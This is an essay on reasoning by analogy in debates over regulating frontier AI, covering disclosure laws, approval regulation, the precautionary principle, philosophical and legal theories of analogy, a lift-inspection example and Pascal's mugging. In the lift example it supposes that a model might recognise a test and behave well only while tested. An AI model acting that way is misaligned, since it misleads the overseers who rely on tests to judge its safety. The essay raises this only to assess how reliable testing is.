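# Reasoning by analogy in debates over regulating advanced AI

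## The rules in dispute and the comparisons made

An argument from analogy draws a conclusion about an unfamiliar thing from a familiar thing that resembles it. Such arguments are common in the debate over how governments should regulate the most capable AI systems. People who want strict rules compare AI to nuclear weapons, aircraft or new medicines, while people who want few rules compare it to electricity or the internet. Some also compare the fear of an AI catastrophe to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger persuades someone to hand over a wallet by promising an immense reward that will almost certainly never come. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* gives a non-exhaustive list of 55 analogies for AI that experts, policymakers and the public have used.

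### Frontier models and the rules proposed for them

Most of the rules in dispute would apply only to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The models that qualify change every few months, so a law needs a fixed test, and California chose computing power. Under the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, a frontier model is one that was trained on a broad body of data using more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, has a general range of outputs, and can be adapted to many distinct tasks. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) adds that computing power used for later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A state department must review the definitions every year, as the National Law Review notes.

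President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 takes another route. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, three federal bodies must design a classified test of what a model can do in cyber operations, and set the threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The two definitions need not pick out the same models. One that cost little to train but was very good at breaking into computers could fall under the order and outside SB 53. (The word "frontier" is itself a metaphor, and appears among the Institute for Law & AI's 55.)

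A precautionary rule restricts an activity, or sets conditions on it, before anyone has proved that it causes harm. Proposals for frontier models range from asking developers for information to banning their development.

Disclosure requirements are the mildest of the rules in dispute. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law requires developers to publish written safety frameworks and report safety incidents, with the heaviest duties on companies with yearly revenue above $500 million. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill as taking "a very light-touch approach". A developer under such a law may still release whatever it likes, provided it publishes what the law requires.

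Mandatory testing with a power to block release goes further. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a version in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. Qualified third parties would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI system, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Rules that keep a product off the market until a regulator or an authorised tester has passed it are called approval regulation, and are familiar from medicines. Federal practice does not go that far. The June order offers the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) stresses that the framework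 is voluntary.

Under licensing, a developer would need permission to do the work at all, as the operator of a nuclear power station does, and the authority could refuse before there was any model to test. Limits on the pace of development, such as a ceiling on computing power or a compulsory wait between generations of models, would bind even a developer with a spotless record. The usual reason for such limits is to let institutions catch up; Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, writes of the need for "space and time" in which the US government can address the threats. The strictest options are a pause or a ban. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence (AI that far surpasses human abilities), as Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports.

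The order is rough. A licence on easy terms could burden a developer less than a test that few models pass.

### The precautionary principle

All of these proposals raise the older question of how much proof a government needs before it acts. One answer is the precautionary principle, which has very different versions.

The standard source for the weak form is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under this principle, "lack of full scientific certainty" does not justify states putting off cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

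The strong form of the precautionary principle permits no activity until someone has shown it to be safe. Ten years before the Rio Declaration, the United Nations' *World Charter for Nature* (1982) said that activities likely to pose a significant risk to nature "should not proceed" where their possible effects "are not fully understood". The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement*, which came out of a 1998 meeting of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists, sets a lower threshold. It places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity once that activity raises a threat of harm to health or the environment.

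The legal scholar Cass Sunstein does not object to the weak form of the precautionary principle. The strong form, as Sunstein (2002) reads it in *The Paralyzing Principle*, is not limited to serious or irreversible damage, and it reverses the burden of proof. He objects that it forbids everything, including regulation, because regulation creates risks too. Long testing of medicines, for example, keeps good drugs from patients as well as dangerous ones. He also works through the example of a stricter limit on arsenic in American drinking water, which would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives. Some researchers think that costly regulation itself kills people by making them poorer, and on the most pessimistic estimate he cites, spending that sum could cause as many as 30 deaths. Sunstein does not endorse the figure, but anyone applying a principle that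 forbids any action with a small risk of serious harm would have to take it into account. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) adds that the strong form seems to give guidance only because people who use it consider some of the risks and overlook the others.

Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that shifting the burden of proof is useful in practice because it requires firms to research the dangers of what they sell. On this reading, the principle determines who must produce the evidence, and the objection that it causes paralysis is much weaker. But someone must still decide how much evidence is enough, and delay still has drawbacks.

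The weak form already bears on the AI debate. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a hypothetical regulator whose scientists mostly believe a new technology to be very dangerous but cannot quantify the risk. According to the article, several prominent participants in the debate hold that policymakers in that position should do nothing. The weak principle rules out uncertainty as a reason for inaction, but it still allows them to object that a measure is not worth its cost, because the Rio text covers only "cost-effective" measures. Amodei makes this kind of argument to explain why he favoured nothing stronger than disclosure in 2023 and 2024. He writes that the dangers were foreseeable but their exact form was not, so an early law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks.

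The weak form is enough to justify a disclosure law. A rule that delays a model's release until it passes a test puts part of the burden of proof on the developer, and a ban that lasts until someone proves AI safe applies the strong form.

### How an argument from analogy runs

The familiar thing from which an analogy argues is the source case. The thing it argues about is the target case, here advanced AI or its regulation. Adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the bare scheme is this:

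1. The source case has features F, and conclusion C held there.
2. The target case has features F.
3. So C probably holds in the target case.

Amodei's case for testing fits the scheme closely. Cars, airplanes and drugs are essential to a modern economy and can kill many people if badly designed or operated (F). Governments regulate their safety, and a federal agency oversees aviation safety (C). Amodei argues that frontier models share F, so they too should have to pass tests. The conclusion may also change when applied to AI, since Amodei would accept private testers, authorised and inspected by the government, instead of a single agency like the one for aviation.

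"Probably" in the third line covers a wide range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places at one end engineers who predict the stresses in a planned structure from water flowing through pipes, because the same equations govern both. The philosopher Thomas Reid is at the other end. He reasoned in 1785 that the other planets might have inhabitants because they orbit the sun as the Earth does and several have moons. No comparison between AI and an older technology rests on shared equations, so all of them fall some way towards Reid's end. A disanalogy is a difference between source and target that weakens or defeats the conclusion. For instance, critics of the nuclear comparison often point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses across most of the economy. Whether a given difference weakens the conclusion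 depends on what makes an analogy good, which is the subject of the next section.

People argue about AI by analogy because it has no direct precedent. An authority that sets standards for bridges can count the bridges that have collapsed. Nobody has a record of what happens when machines outperform people at most intellectual work, so regulators can only consult the history of other things. Archaeologists faced a similar problem when they tried to find out what the odd marks on the necks of ancient Peruvian pots meant. They looked at living potters in Peru, who use such marks to tell their own pots from others in a shared kiln, and inferred that the ancient marks probably served the same purpose.

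People also use analogies out of habit. According to an essay on metaphors for AI published by the Rockefeller Foundation, they "tame" something new by looking for familiar past situations. The Institute for Law & AI gives further reasons why lawyers do this: existing categories come to mind most easily, and stretching an old law takes less work than negotiating a new one. The choice of category can greatly affect the legal outcome. Artists suing the makers of image generators described the systems as collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Defenders compared them to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, which would mean either that copyright law does not govern the training or that the training is fair use.

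### What the comparisons are for

People can use analogies for three purposes in debates about regulation. The first is to show that a danger is real, as when people compare the risk from advanced AI to the risk of nuclear war to establish that a technology can threaten everyone. The second is to suggest the form of a rule or an institution. Slotkin (2026), a US senator, proposed a Joint Committee on AI with power over legislation and oversight, modelled on the one Congress created for nuclear energy in the 1940s. The third is to predict whether a rule will work. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, dismisses an AI regulator as "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicts long waits for approval that would handicap the country against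 China.

Some uses of an analogy require a closer likeness than others. A committee from the 1940s can be a useful template even if AI has little in common with uranium. Sacks's forecast requires a closer likeness, because it holds only if whatever causes queues at a licensing office would also cause them at an AI regulator. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many used the comparison in ways that require no close resemblance. They drew on it for terms to describe rivalry between states, for examples of policies that would fail for AI, and to make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss.

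A source case also does not settle which rule to adopt. Gibbons judges that the nuclear comparison has won out over its competitors, but the people who use it want opposing policies. Some use it to argue for an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities around the world. In 2024, a commission advising the US Congress on China drew on it to recommend a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI. Amodei compares AI to aircraft for now, but expects that the most powerful systems may come to look more like weaponizable nuclear material, and says that stricter rules might then be necessary.

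The comparison with electricity and computing is usually used to argue for patience, on the view that standards and laws catch up as a technology spreads. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, finds that this comparison fits most present uses of AI, but wants independent audits, staged release and international coordination for extreme uses, where the comparison with nuclear technology fits better. In the wider debate, people often choose between these comparisons according to which mistake they fear more. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes AI policy as swinging between fear of stifled innovation and fear of catastrophe, much like earlier debates over biotechnology, nuclear energy and the internet.

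In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at a New York hotel and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research, as Kayser-Bril (2026) recounts in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. People who want early AI rules usually draw the lesson that a call for more evidence can be a way to stall. Kayser-Bril instead argues that AI companies have reversed the tactic and flood the debate with possible future risks. Another comparison, Pascal's mugging, is used to argue against strict rules. *Rules for Robots*, a framework for AI governance by Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, tells regulators to remember trade-offs and "avoid Pascal's mugging". The phrase refers to reasoning in which a large enough catastrophe can justify almost any rule, however improbable the catastrophe is.

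| Comparison | Rule it supports or opposes | A typical user |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Supports international inspection and control; also supports a state-led race | Sam Altman of OpenAI for an international body, as Hatz records; the congressional commission for the race, as Gibbons records |
| Aircraft and medicines | Supports mandatory testing with power to block release | Amodei |
| Electricity and the internet | Opposes strict early rules; supports gradual adaptation | Makrehchi, for most present uses of AI |
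| Tobacco | Supports acting early, over industry calls for more research | Kayser-Bril for the history, though with a different lesson for AI |
| Pascal's mugging | Opposes strict rules that rest on a small chance of catastrophe | Broughel |

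## What makes an analogy a good argument

The simplest way to judge an analogy is to count similarities and differences. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill held that if two things agree in nine of the ten properties compared, there is a 0.9 probability that they agree in any further one, so long as people know both things well. Someone who applied Mill's method to AI and nuclear weapons would list the similarities (both could kill huge numbers of people, both feed rivalry between states) and the differences (people use AI, but not nuclear weapons, for everyday tasks such as drafting emails) and see which list was longer.

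The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons why counting likenesses and differences does not work as a test of an analogy. Properties have no natural unit, so "dangerous" can count as one likeness or a dozen, depending on how finely someone divides the dangers. The counts are also partisan, because advocates look for likenesses and critics look for differences.

An exact similarity is worthless in an argument by analogy if it is irrelevant to the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", among swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", among line segments. Each swan has the same colour as itself, if one swan matches a second then the second matches the first, and if the second also matches a third then so does the first. The same is true of congruent line segments. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups,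 but nobody concludes that congruent line segments do, because the shared logical properties have no bearing on flocking.

A useful test of an analogy has to pick out the similarities that bear on the conclusion. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have proposed such tests in very different terms, but most of the tests depend on how the features of the source case are connected to one another.

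### The connection inside the source case

In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including giving light, travelling through metals and killing animals. He knew that pointed metal attracted the fluid, and he guessed that it would attract lightning too. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse, whose *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966) built on John Maynard Keynes's vocabulary, would call the twelve shared properties the positive analogy. Known differences make up the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of facts about the source case (here, the electrical fluid) that nobody has yet checked in the target case (lightning). The argument's conclusion is that one of these facts holds in the target case too.

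Hesse set out the two cases in a table with a column for each. Similarities run horizontally between the columns, and vertical relations connect properties of the source case within its own column. Her main requirement is a vertical relation that is causal, connecting the properties that the two cases share to the property that the argument transfers. She also required that no known difference between the cases affect anything essential to that connection. For example, physicists had treated heat as something like a flowing fluid. Hesse thought the analogy became unacceptable once they learned that the total amount of heat can change, because the theory of fluid flow depends on the amount of fluid staying the same.

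Franklin's argument suggests that Hesse asked for too much. Franklin knew of no cause that linked the twelve properties to the pull of pointed metal, only that they went together, and he still had good reason to write "Let the experiment be made." The philosopher Paul Bartha accepts a wider range of connections in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2009). He proposes that a good analogical argument states a clear relationship that can be generalised, and he sets two conditions. The first is a prior association, which means the source case must show a clear link between the shared features and the transferred one. This link may be a cause, a correlation, a mathematical proof or a function. The second is that the same link could hold in the target case, which requires above all that there is no critical disanalogy.

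A disanalogy is critical only if it affects an assumption that the original argument uses. For example, of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, of all boxes with the same surface area, the cube should have the largest volume. This conjecture is reasonable even though rectangles and boxes differ in their number of dimensions, which seems essential. To assess it, a mathematician would check whether any assumption in the proof for rectangles lacks a counterpart in three dimensions.

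No one can formally prove that a regulation works, so an argument by analogy has to rely on the regulation's history. Someone who argues that governments should test AI as they test aircraft needs evidence that testing made flying safer and an explanation of how it did so, beyond the fact that both technologies can kill people.

Psychologists reached a related view by studying how people draw analogies. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds among different elements, whether or not the elements resemble each other. Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, give the example of an electric circuit and a plumbing system. Wires do not look like pipes, but the voltage drop along a wire equals the current times a constant resistance (Δv = iR), just as the pressure drop along a pipe equals the flow rate times a constant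 (Δp = Fk). Each quantity in one equation has a counterpart in the same position in the other.

The central claim of Gentner's structure-mapping theory is that a relation is more likely to carry over from one case to another if it belongs to a system of connected relations than if it stands alone. Shared surface features, such as the fact that people "launch" both missiles and AI models, count for little. A shared chain of causes would count for much more, for example if in both fields rivalry made developers secretive, secrecy hid accidents, and hidden accidents happened again.

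Shared structure is not enough to make an analogy a good argument, and sometimes a closer match makes a worse one. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which is some reason to think that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars is frozen today and was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so present-day Mars is more like Antarctica. But ancient Mars was more likely to support life because cold hinders life, so the difference in temperature strengthens the argument for life there. Judging an analogy therefore requires knowing how each feature affects the conclusion, which can't be learned by counting matching relations.

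### The principle behind a legal analogy

Courts must treat like cases alike, so judges have long argued over which similarities matter. Sunstein (2021), in *Analogical Reasoning*, divides the process into five steps. A source case has certain characteristics, a new case shares some or all of them, and the law treats the source case in a certain way. The judge then finds or creates a principle that explains this treatment, and applies it to the new case. Sunstein considers identifying the principle the crucial and hardest step.

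English law on careless manufacturers shows why the principle behind an analogy matters. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. Its principle was that makers owe reasonable care to people whom their carelessness could foreseeably harm and who have no chance to examine the product first. In 1941 a court extended this principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repair work made a lift collapse. But a workman injured by a defective crane could not rely on it, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. A lift looks much more like a crane than like a bottle of ginger beer, but the principle covered the lift and the bottle and not the crane.

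Without a principle, surface features can support either side. The Berkman Klein Center's *legal reasoning* gives the example of a hypothetical judge who must classify the car, knowing that the law treats trains as inherently dangerous but not wagons. Cars are made of metal, like trains, but have four wheels, like wagons. The judge can make progress only with a general principle, such as that vehicles under less physical control need more careful regulation.

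The legal philosopher Scott Brewer splits Sunstein's principle into two parts. The analogy-warranting rule is a general statement that things with the shared features also have the inferred one. The analogy-warranting rationale is the reason for believing that rule. *Indefeasible Analogical Argument* (Brewer, 2018) gives the example of a contract to sell a farm with its "cows, chickens, pigs, sheep, and other farm animals". The farmer has a pet dog that sometimes works as a shepherd, and the question is whether the buyer gets the dog.

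1. For the buyer: the cows, chickens and pigs produce income, and so does the dog when it herds. The rule is that every income-producing animal on the farm goes with the farm. The rationale is that by the custom of the trade a sale includes whatever contributes to the farm's income.
2. For the farmer: both parties meant to include the cows, and they did not both mean to include the dog. The rule is that an income-producing animal goes with the farm only if the parties intended it to. The rationale is that when a contract is unclear, the parties' intention governs.

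The two sides agree on the facts about the dog. They disagree about whether custom or intention should decide, so a longer list of similarities between dogs and cows would not help them.

The farmer's reply also shows that a good disanalogy adds a condition to the rule. *Exemplary Reasoning* (Brewer, 1996) describes the same move in *Mills v. Wyman*, a Massachusetts case about a father who promised to repay a stranger who had nursed his gravely ill son, then went back on his word. Earlier judges had said that a moral obligation was enough to make a promise binding. Chief Judge Parker noticed that in all those cases the person had once owed a legally valid debt, which bankruptcy or some other rule of law had cancelled. He therefore read the precedents as requiring both a moral obligation and a cancelled debt. The father had never owed a debt, so he did not have to pay.

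### Borrowed law and borrowed history

Sometimes no source case fits. Crootof's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (2018) examines four comparisons for weapons that select and attack targets without a human operator. The most common are with ordinary weapons and with human soldiers, and the choice between them can settle a legal question without argument. For example, the law of war requires armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Autonomous weapons would be lawful under the rule for ordinary weapons, because an army can use them in a way that respects this distinction. But a soldier must be able to draw the distinction personally, which Crootof writes that autonomous weapons could not do.

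Both sides in the debate over banning such weapons switch between the two comparisons as it suits them. Supporters treat the machines as soldiers when arguing that they would break the law and show no mercy, but as weapons when arguing that a ban could work, since bans on other weapons have. Opponents treat them as weapons that an army can use lawfully, and then as soldiers who never get tired or vengeful. Crootof admits that she switched in her own earlier work, but she does not think switching is always wrong. A self-driving truck may be a "vehicle" when the question is what speed limit applies and a "driver" when the question is who pays for an accident, provided that someone gives a reason for each choice.

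Her less familiar comparisons fail because the relevant law either serves a different purpose or barely exists. Child soldiers, like autonomous weapons, act independently and may not be criminally responsible for what they do. But states ban the use of child soldiers mainly to protect children from war, and machines need no such protection. Animals are in many ways the closest match, since they are trained and unpredictable and cannot learn the law. However, there is almost no international law about animals in combat, so the comparison offers little law to apply to autonomous weapons.

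Crootof also objects that analogies limit the imagination. The phrase "driverless car" suggests a privately owned car with nobody at the wheel, but the technology might develop into a network of vehicles for hire. She adds that weapons change, so "the analogy that works today will not necessarily work tomorrow." She concludes that autonomous weapons need new law of their own. The military lawyer Charles Dunlap disagrees and argues that strictly following the existing law of war is the best way to regulate any weapon. Crootof's examples are good evidence against the claim that existing law covers everything, but weaker evidence against using analogies to draft new law, because her own proposals borrow legal review from the law of weapons, and training from the law of soldiers.

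Political leaders use analogies with less discipline than judges, since nobody requires them to state a principle. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May recommended that, before debating what to do, officials separate what they know from what is unclear and what they presume, then list the similarities and differences between the past case and the present one. The list of differences is the more valuable one, because someone who already likes an analogy is unlikely to look for differences. But to tell which similarities and differences matter, officials also need an account of what caused the outcome in the past case.

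In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) asked whether leaders reason from such comparisons or only use them to justify decisions they have already made. He used declassified documents and interviews with senior officials to study how the United States came to fight in Vietnam in 1965. Three comparisons dominated. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and leaders concluded that they should never appease an aggressor. In Korea, from 1950, American troops defended a non-communist south against a communist north. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese forces defeated the French.

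In *Analogies at War*, Khong concludes that analogies to Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu can account for American choices in Vietnam, and that officials used them to help with judgments such as what was at stake and how likely success was. Because officials may misremember their motives in interviews, the documents are important evidence. The Korean analogy favored gradual escalation, and Munich was a reason not to back down. Dien Bien Phu was a warning against intervening at all, but it carried less weight. Khong draws on psychology to explain why policymakers often use analogies badly. They choose them for superficial similarities and keep them despite contrary evidence. Experiments can test whether analogies also sway the public.

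### Five questions

These theories yield five questions for any argument that compares AI with something else.

1. What exactly is the conclusion? Bartha's work is behind this question, because a difference is critical only in relation to a particular conclusion. Nuclear history might support a case for international inspectors and give no support to a ban.
2. Which feature of the source case made the rule necessary or effective? This is Hesse's vertical relation, and Sunstein's fourth step is the search for it. Gentner's work is a reason to expect the answer to be a chain of causes and not a surface likeness.
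3. Does advanced AI have that feature now? Crootof's warning that a fit may not last applies in both directions. A comparison that was far-fetched for the models of 2020 could be apt today.
4. Is there a difference that defeats the conclusion? Neustadt and May's list is a way to find candidates. Brewer's account of disanalogy is a way to tell whether a candidate defeats the conclusion or only adds a condition to the rule.
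5. Do rival source cases with the same feature point the same way? Khong's history shows the cost of neglecting this, since Dien Bien Phu was at least as relevant to a war in Vietnam as Korea was.

Comparing rival cases also gives some protection against choosing a source case for its convenient result. Counting outcomes across a whole reference class, the set of past cases to which the new one belongs, is more systematic, but someone must then choose the class.

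### A worked example: lifts and AI models

The argument "lifts are inspected before use, so AI models should be" has a vague conclusion. It could mean that officials should look at every chatbot, or that expert testers should examine only frontier models. The inspectors might be able to block a release, or only to publish their findings. Suppose the speaker wants approval regulation for frontier models because they think it would prevent serious harm.

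Lifts seem to need inspection because riders cannot examine the cable or the brake, and a fault in either could kill them. Being made of metal and moving people up and down is a weaker explanation, since a staircase that took people just as high would not need the same inspection. The English court that dealt with the collapsed lift relied on something similar to the first explanation. Yet people who drink ginger beer cannot examine it either, and in that case the House of Lords made the manufacturer pay damages after the harm but did not order anyone to inspect bottles. A hidden fault therefore explains why the maker must take care, but not why lifts must be inspected before anyone is harmed. One plausible reason for inspecting them first is that damages come too late for people who have died.

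Inspection is also effective, because engineers know how lifts fail. An inspector can load a lift, check whether the brake holds, and be fairly confident that it will behave the same way when people ride in it next week. In Brewer's terms, the analogy-warranting rule is now that a product should pass inspection before use if a hidden fault in it could kill people, those people cannot check it themselves, and inspection reliably reveals such faults. The rationale is that preventing deaths is better than paying compensation for them, when inspection can prevent them at a reasonable cost.

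Set out in Hesse's columns, the comparison looks like this:

| | Lift | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness | Riders cannot examine the cable or brake | Users cannot examine what training has produced |
| Likeness, for some models | A fault can kill | Misuse or malfunction could kill |
| Difference without effect | Made of steel | Made of software |
| Difference that strengthens the conclusion | A faulty lift stays in its building | People can copy a model once its files are public |
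| Difference that weakens the conclusion | Stays much the same after inspection | Developers and users can modify it after release |
| Not yet settled | Passing the inspection is good evidence of safety | Is passing a test good evidence of safety? |

Frontier models have hidden faults in the relevant sense. A model consists of billions of numbers, and neither users nor developers can tell from them how it will behave. Whether a fault could kill someone depends on the model. A fault in a model that only sorts holiday photographs could not, so the argument covers only models capable enough to do serious damage, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon.

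The analogy is weakest where it assumes that inspection is reliable. If a model plans a cyberattack when testers ask it to, they know it can, but if it fails, they may only have asked badly. A lift also behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is on board, whereas a model that recognised a test might behave well only during the test. If models did that often, a pass would be poor evidence of safety and the analogy would fail. Only evidence about AI models can show how often they do it.

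Modification after release weakens the argument less. It adds the condition that testers must examine the model again after any substantial change, much as Parker added a condition in *Mills v. Wyman*. The ease of copying strengthens the argument, as ancient warmth does in the Mars example. An owner can shut a faulty lift, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so a check before release matters more.

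Ordinary software is a rival source case that fits the rule. It is full of hidden faults, and companies usually release it without permission and repair it later, but most of those faults cannot kill anyone. Where they can, as in a pacemaker's software, regulators review the product first. Ginger beer is harder to reconcile with the rule because its hidden faults can also endanger health, and it leaves open the possibility that liability would be enough for many models.

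After these repairs, the argument supports the conclusion that models whose faults could kill people should be tested before release for dangers that tests can detect, and retested after major changes. This conclusion is narrower than the slogan, and its strength still depends on how good the tests are.

### Do analogies support conclusions at all?

Some theorists would say that the comparison with lifts only suggested that conclusion and did not support it. Henry Prakken, who studies the logic of legal argument, holds that analogies only suggest hypotheses. Brewer discusses Prakken's example from Dutch law, under which selling a house does not end an existing lease. To decide whether giving the house away ends the lease, Dutch lawyers reasoned that sales and gifts are both transfers of property, and that the statute rests on a wider principle that transferring property does not end a lease.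 Prakken argues that once they have this principle they can apply it directly to gifts, and that the comparison only helped them find it. He adds that when two cases match imperfectly, an opponent can always use the differences to build a rule for the opposite result.

Larry Alexander's *Bad Beginnings* calls the idea that law has its own special form of reasoning by analogy a fantasy. It rejects the belief that trained lawyers can simply see which cases are alike. Schauer and Spellman's *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* (2017) defends part of that belief, arguing that the similarities people notice depend on their expertise. This may well be how lawyers find analogies, but it helps less with AI policy, where no profession has centuries of cases to draw on and where a nuclear engineer and a software developer may notice quite different similarities.

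The doubt also has a mathematical version. On the Bayesian account, evidence E supports a hypothesis H, given background knowledge K, only if learning E makes H more probable, so that Pr(H | E and K) is greater than Pr(H | K). But the facts in an analogy are usually already known. Everyone in the debate knows that lifts undergo inspection, for example, so E is already part of K, the two probabilities are equal, and the analogy gives H no support.

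Brewer replies to Prakken that opposing rules are easy to invent but hard to justify. Any two things have infinitely many similarities and differences, so an analogy needs a rationale for which ones matter, and not every rationale is credible. He also argues that some analogies are conclusive. In a 1960 American case, a buyer ordered "chicken" in two weights and received some old, tough birds among the heavier ones. The buyer argued that the lighter birds had to be young, because old ones do not come in that size, and that the heavier ones must therefore be young too. Judge Friendly replied that a contract for apples of two sizes could be filled with different kinds of apple, even if only one kind came in both sizes. The two arguments have the same form, so if one is invalid, so is the other.

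No law of logic connects lifts to AI, so a forecast about regulation cannot have Friendly's certainty. But his method works well for refutation. For example, a single medicine awaiting approval disproves the claim that governments never hold back a product before anyone has proved it harmful.

An analogy still needs its source case even when a general rule supports it. Suppose a used car's value depends entirely on its make, year, mileage, colour, condition and accident history. Someone who knows this still cannot price a car without the price of another car that matches it on all six points. Similarly, a theory of which factors determine whether inspection works would not show that inspection works when those factors are present. The record of lifts could show that. Unfortunately, nobody has a complete list of the factors for AI, so the inference remains uncertain.

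Bayesians reply that a hypothesis needs a starting probability high enough to be worth testing before evidence can raise that probability. The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested that analogies are one of the main ways to show that a hypothesis deserves such a starting probability. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine, and conjectured that the compound might also kill pain. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people showed that it did. The likeness to morphine was a reason to run the tests, which supplied the proof. Bartha likewise claims only that analogies meeting his conditions make a hypothesis plausible enough to investigate.

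Legislators cannot always investigate a danger before acting, because they have to decide what the law will be in the meantime. How much evidence they need depends on the rule. A disclosure law puts a fairly light burden on developers and produces evidence about the danger, so a plausible analogy may be reason enough to pass one. A ban on developing more capable models is far more burdensome and would stop some of the research that could show whether it was needed, so its supporters need direct evidence about AI as well as a good analogy.

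## Pascal's mugging and risks of small probability

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment, so unlike nuclear weapons and aircraft, it has no history to consult. People who compare an AI rule to it are still arguing by analogy. They claim that paying the mugger would be a mistake and that the case for the rule resembles the case for paying, so adopting the rule would be a mistake too. The analogy holds only if the case for the rule shares whatever makes paying the mugger a mistake, and philosophers disagree about what that is.

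### The mugger's offer

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), which imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 simulated people. The arrows are shorthand for very large numbers: 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3, which has one arrow fewer than Yudkowsky's number, is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion threes.

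An expected-value maximiser multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and picks the action with the highest total. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but a tiny chance that the threat is real can still decide the choice if enough lives are at stake. Under Solomonoff induction, one formal way to set starting probabilities, a hypothesis is less probable if the shortest computer program that describes it is longer. Since 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only a few symbols to write, a threat to kill that many people is hardly more complicated than a threat to kill a thousand, and so hardly less probable, even though the stakes are enormously higher.

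The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the problem into a dialogue with smaller numbers in *Pascal's mugging* (2009). Pascal's wallet holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to him. He puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The mugger promises him 10¹⁸ extra happy days. The expected gain is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 days, minus the one day the money is worth, so Pascal hands over his wallet.

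Pascal does better earlier in the dialogue, before the mugger mentions magic. He grants a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would repay ten times the wallet's contents, but a much lower chance that he would repay 2,000 times, because he doubts the mugger has that much money. If p(n) is Pascal's credence that the mugger will deliver a payoff of n, the expected value of the promise is n × p(n). Whether Pascal's growing doubt protects him therefore depends on how fast p(n) falls as n grows.

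- If p(n) = c/n², the expected value is c/n, and bigger promises are worth less.
- If p(n) = c/n, every promise is worth c.
- If p(n) = c/√n, the expected value is c√n, which has no limit. Promising 100 times as much makes the mugger 10 times less believable and the offer 10 times more attractive.

Claiming magic powers helps the mugger because the offer then loses believability more slowly as the promised reward grows. Once Pascal gives some credence to a being who can produce any amount of happiness, the exact amount promised makes little difference to how believable the offer is.

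Pascal could also avoid paying by valuing extra happiness less and less, so that its total value never exceeds some ceiling. Bostrom rules this out by stipulating that Pascal counts 2,000 happy days as exactly twice as good as 1,000, and so on without limit. Yudkowsky had no satisfactory solution, but wrote that he would question his grasp of rationality before he paid.

### Pascal's wager and the catastrophe principle

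The historical Blaise Pascal offered a different bet. He argued that a sensible person should believe in God, because belief requires only a finite sacrifice and might bring eternal happiness. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the size of the probability does not matter. Denis Diderot replied, as The New Republic recounts, that "an imam could say just the same." There might also be a god who rewards honest doubters and punishes people who believe for the sake of a bet. If every option might bring an infinite reward, comparing expected rewards cannot show which one to choose.

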